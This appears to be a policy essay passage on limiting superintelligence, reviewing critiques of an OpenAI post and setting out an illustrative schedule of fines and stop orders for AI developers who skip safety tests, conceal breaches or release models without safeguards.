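Hours later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen over time, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure.

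Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Parekh likewise finds no enforcement and no role for government in the post. The education writer Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, more bluntly called it a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

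That is a little harsh, since OpenAI reports that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". But OpenAI chose to pause, and the post gives no reason to think that a rival would have to do the same. Perplexity might help to show that a model has passed a threshold, but it can't show whether the safeguards were good enough, which a regulator would need to know to judge how serious a breach was.

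### An illustrative schedule

The schedule below illustrates how the steps could fit together for a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. All the figures are invented, and a real regulator would need better ones.

| Breach | Fine | If the developer reports it first | If it happens again within two years | Stop order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late safety report | $200,000 a day after three days' grace | No fine for the first 14 days if it gives notice before the deadline | The daily fine doubles | After 30 days, no new releases until the report arrives |
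| Skipped test | $40 million | $16 million (60% off) | The fine doubles each time | No updates to the model until the developer runs the test; a fourth skipped test blocks the next model |
| Release without required safeguards | $600 million, plus the profits from the release | $300 million (50% off), plus the profits | The fine doubles | The model comes off sale at once until the safeguards work; a repeat also blocks new models for six months |
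| Skipped test that the developer conceals with false records | $240 million | $20 million if it confesses before anyone else reports it | The fine doubles | No new releases until outside evaluators have checked the past year's tests |

A late report is the simplest case. A regulator expecting a report will notice when it doesn't arrive, so the fine can be small. The fine for a report 30 days late is $5.4 million, which is enough to get the attention of the people responsible for it.

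If a new model will raise revenue by 4% and the skipped test takes a week, launching a week early is worth about $15 million. If the chance of detection is one in two, the expected fine is $20 million, so skipping the test doesn't pay. If the developer skips it anyway, perhaps by mistake, reporting the violation costs $16 million. The discounted fine for self-reporting should be, as it is here, less than the expected fine for keeping quiet and slightly more than the gain from skipping the test.

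The fine for concealment has to make up for the lower chance of getting caught. If false records cut that chance from 50% to 10%, the expected value of a $40 million fine falls from $20 million to $4 million. Multiplying the fine by six raises this to $24 million, so lying is worse for the developer than silence. A developer that has lied can still confess and pay $20 million, which is more than it would have paid after an honest report but less than the expected fine for continuing to lie. The offer ends once an employee or an evaluator has come forward, which gives the developer a reason to confess quickly.

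A developer caught skipping a test on four models in two years pays a fine that doubles each time, from $40 million for the first breach to $320 million for the fourth. The fines total $600 million, or 3% of its annual revenue, and the fourth breach also blocks its next model. Under SB 53, the most it could pay for four violations is $4 million. Smaller lapses, such as leaving out parts of several tests, would count towards a running total so that the developer couldn't split one skipped test into many small lapses. A first breach that it reported promptly wouldn't count as an earlier offence.

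Harrington's watch list would add to this. If evaluators check all of the developer's tests after its first breach, the chance of detecting another might rise from 50% to 90%. The expected fine for a second skipped test would then be $72 million, compared with $20 million for the first, although the fine itself would only double.

Releasing a model without safeguards brings the highest penalty, a stop order, immediately. The order covers only that model and leaves the developer's other products on sale, which makes it easier for a government to carry out. In the earlier example, pausing would cost a company $500 million. Suppose a company that didn't pause had to hand back that entire gain and pay a $600 million fine, with 50% off the fine if it reported the violation. With an 80% chance of detection, the expected cost of staying silent is 80% of $1.1 billion, or $880 million, while reporting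 costs $800 million. The discount has to be large because it applies only to the fine. With 25% off, reporting would cost $950 million and the developer would keep quiet.

The weakest part of the schedule is the assumption that the regulator always acts. If the developer sees a one-in-four chance that the regulator will back down, its expected cost of staying silent falls from $880 million to $660 million. That is still more than the $500 million it stands to gain from the release, so it would still expect to lose money by going ahead. But staying silent would cost less than the $800 million cost of reporting, so the developer would stop reporting these breaches.

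Concealing a release without safeguards is harder to deal with. Multiplying that fine by six as well would produce $3.6 billion, or 18% of annual revenue, and a government might hesitate to collect it. It might be better to require an executive to sign each safety statement and face personal penalties for a deliberate lie. The government could then punish the person responsible without threatening the company's survival.
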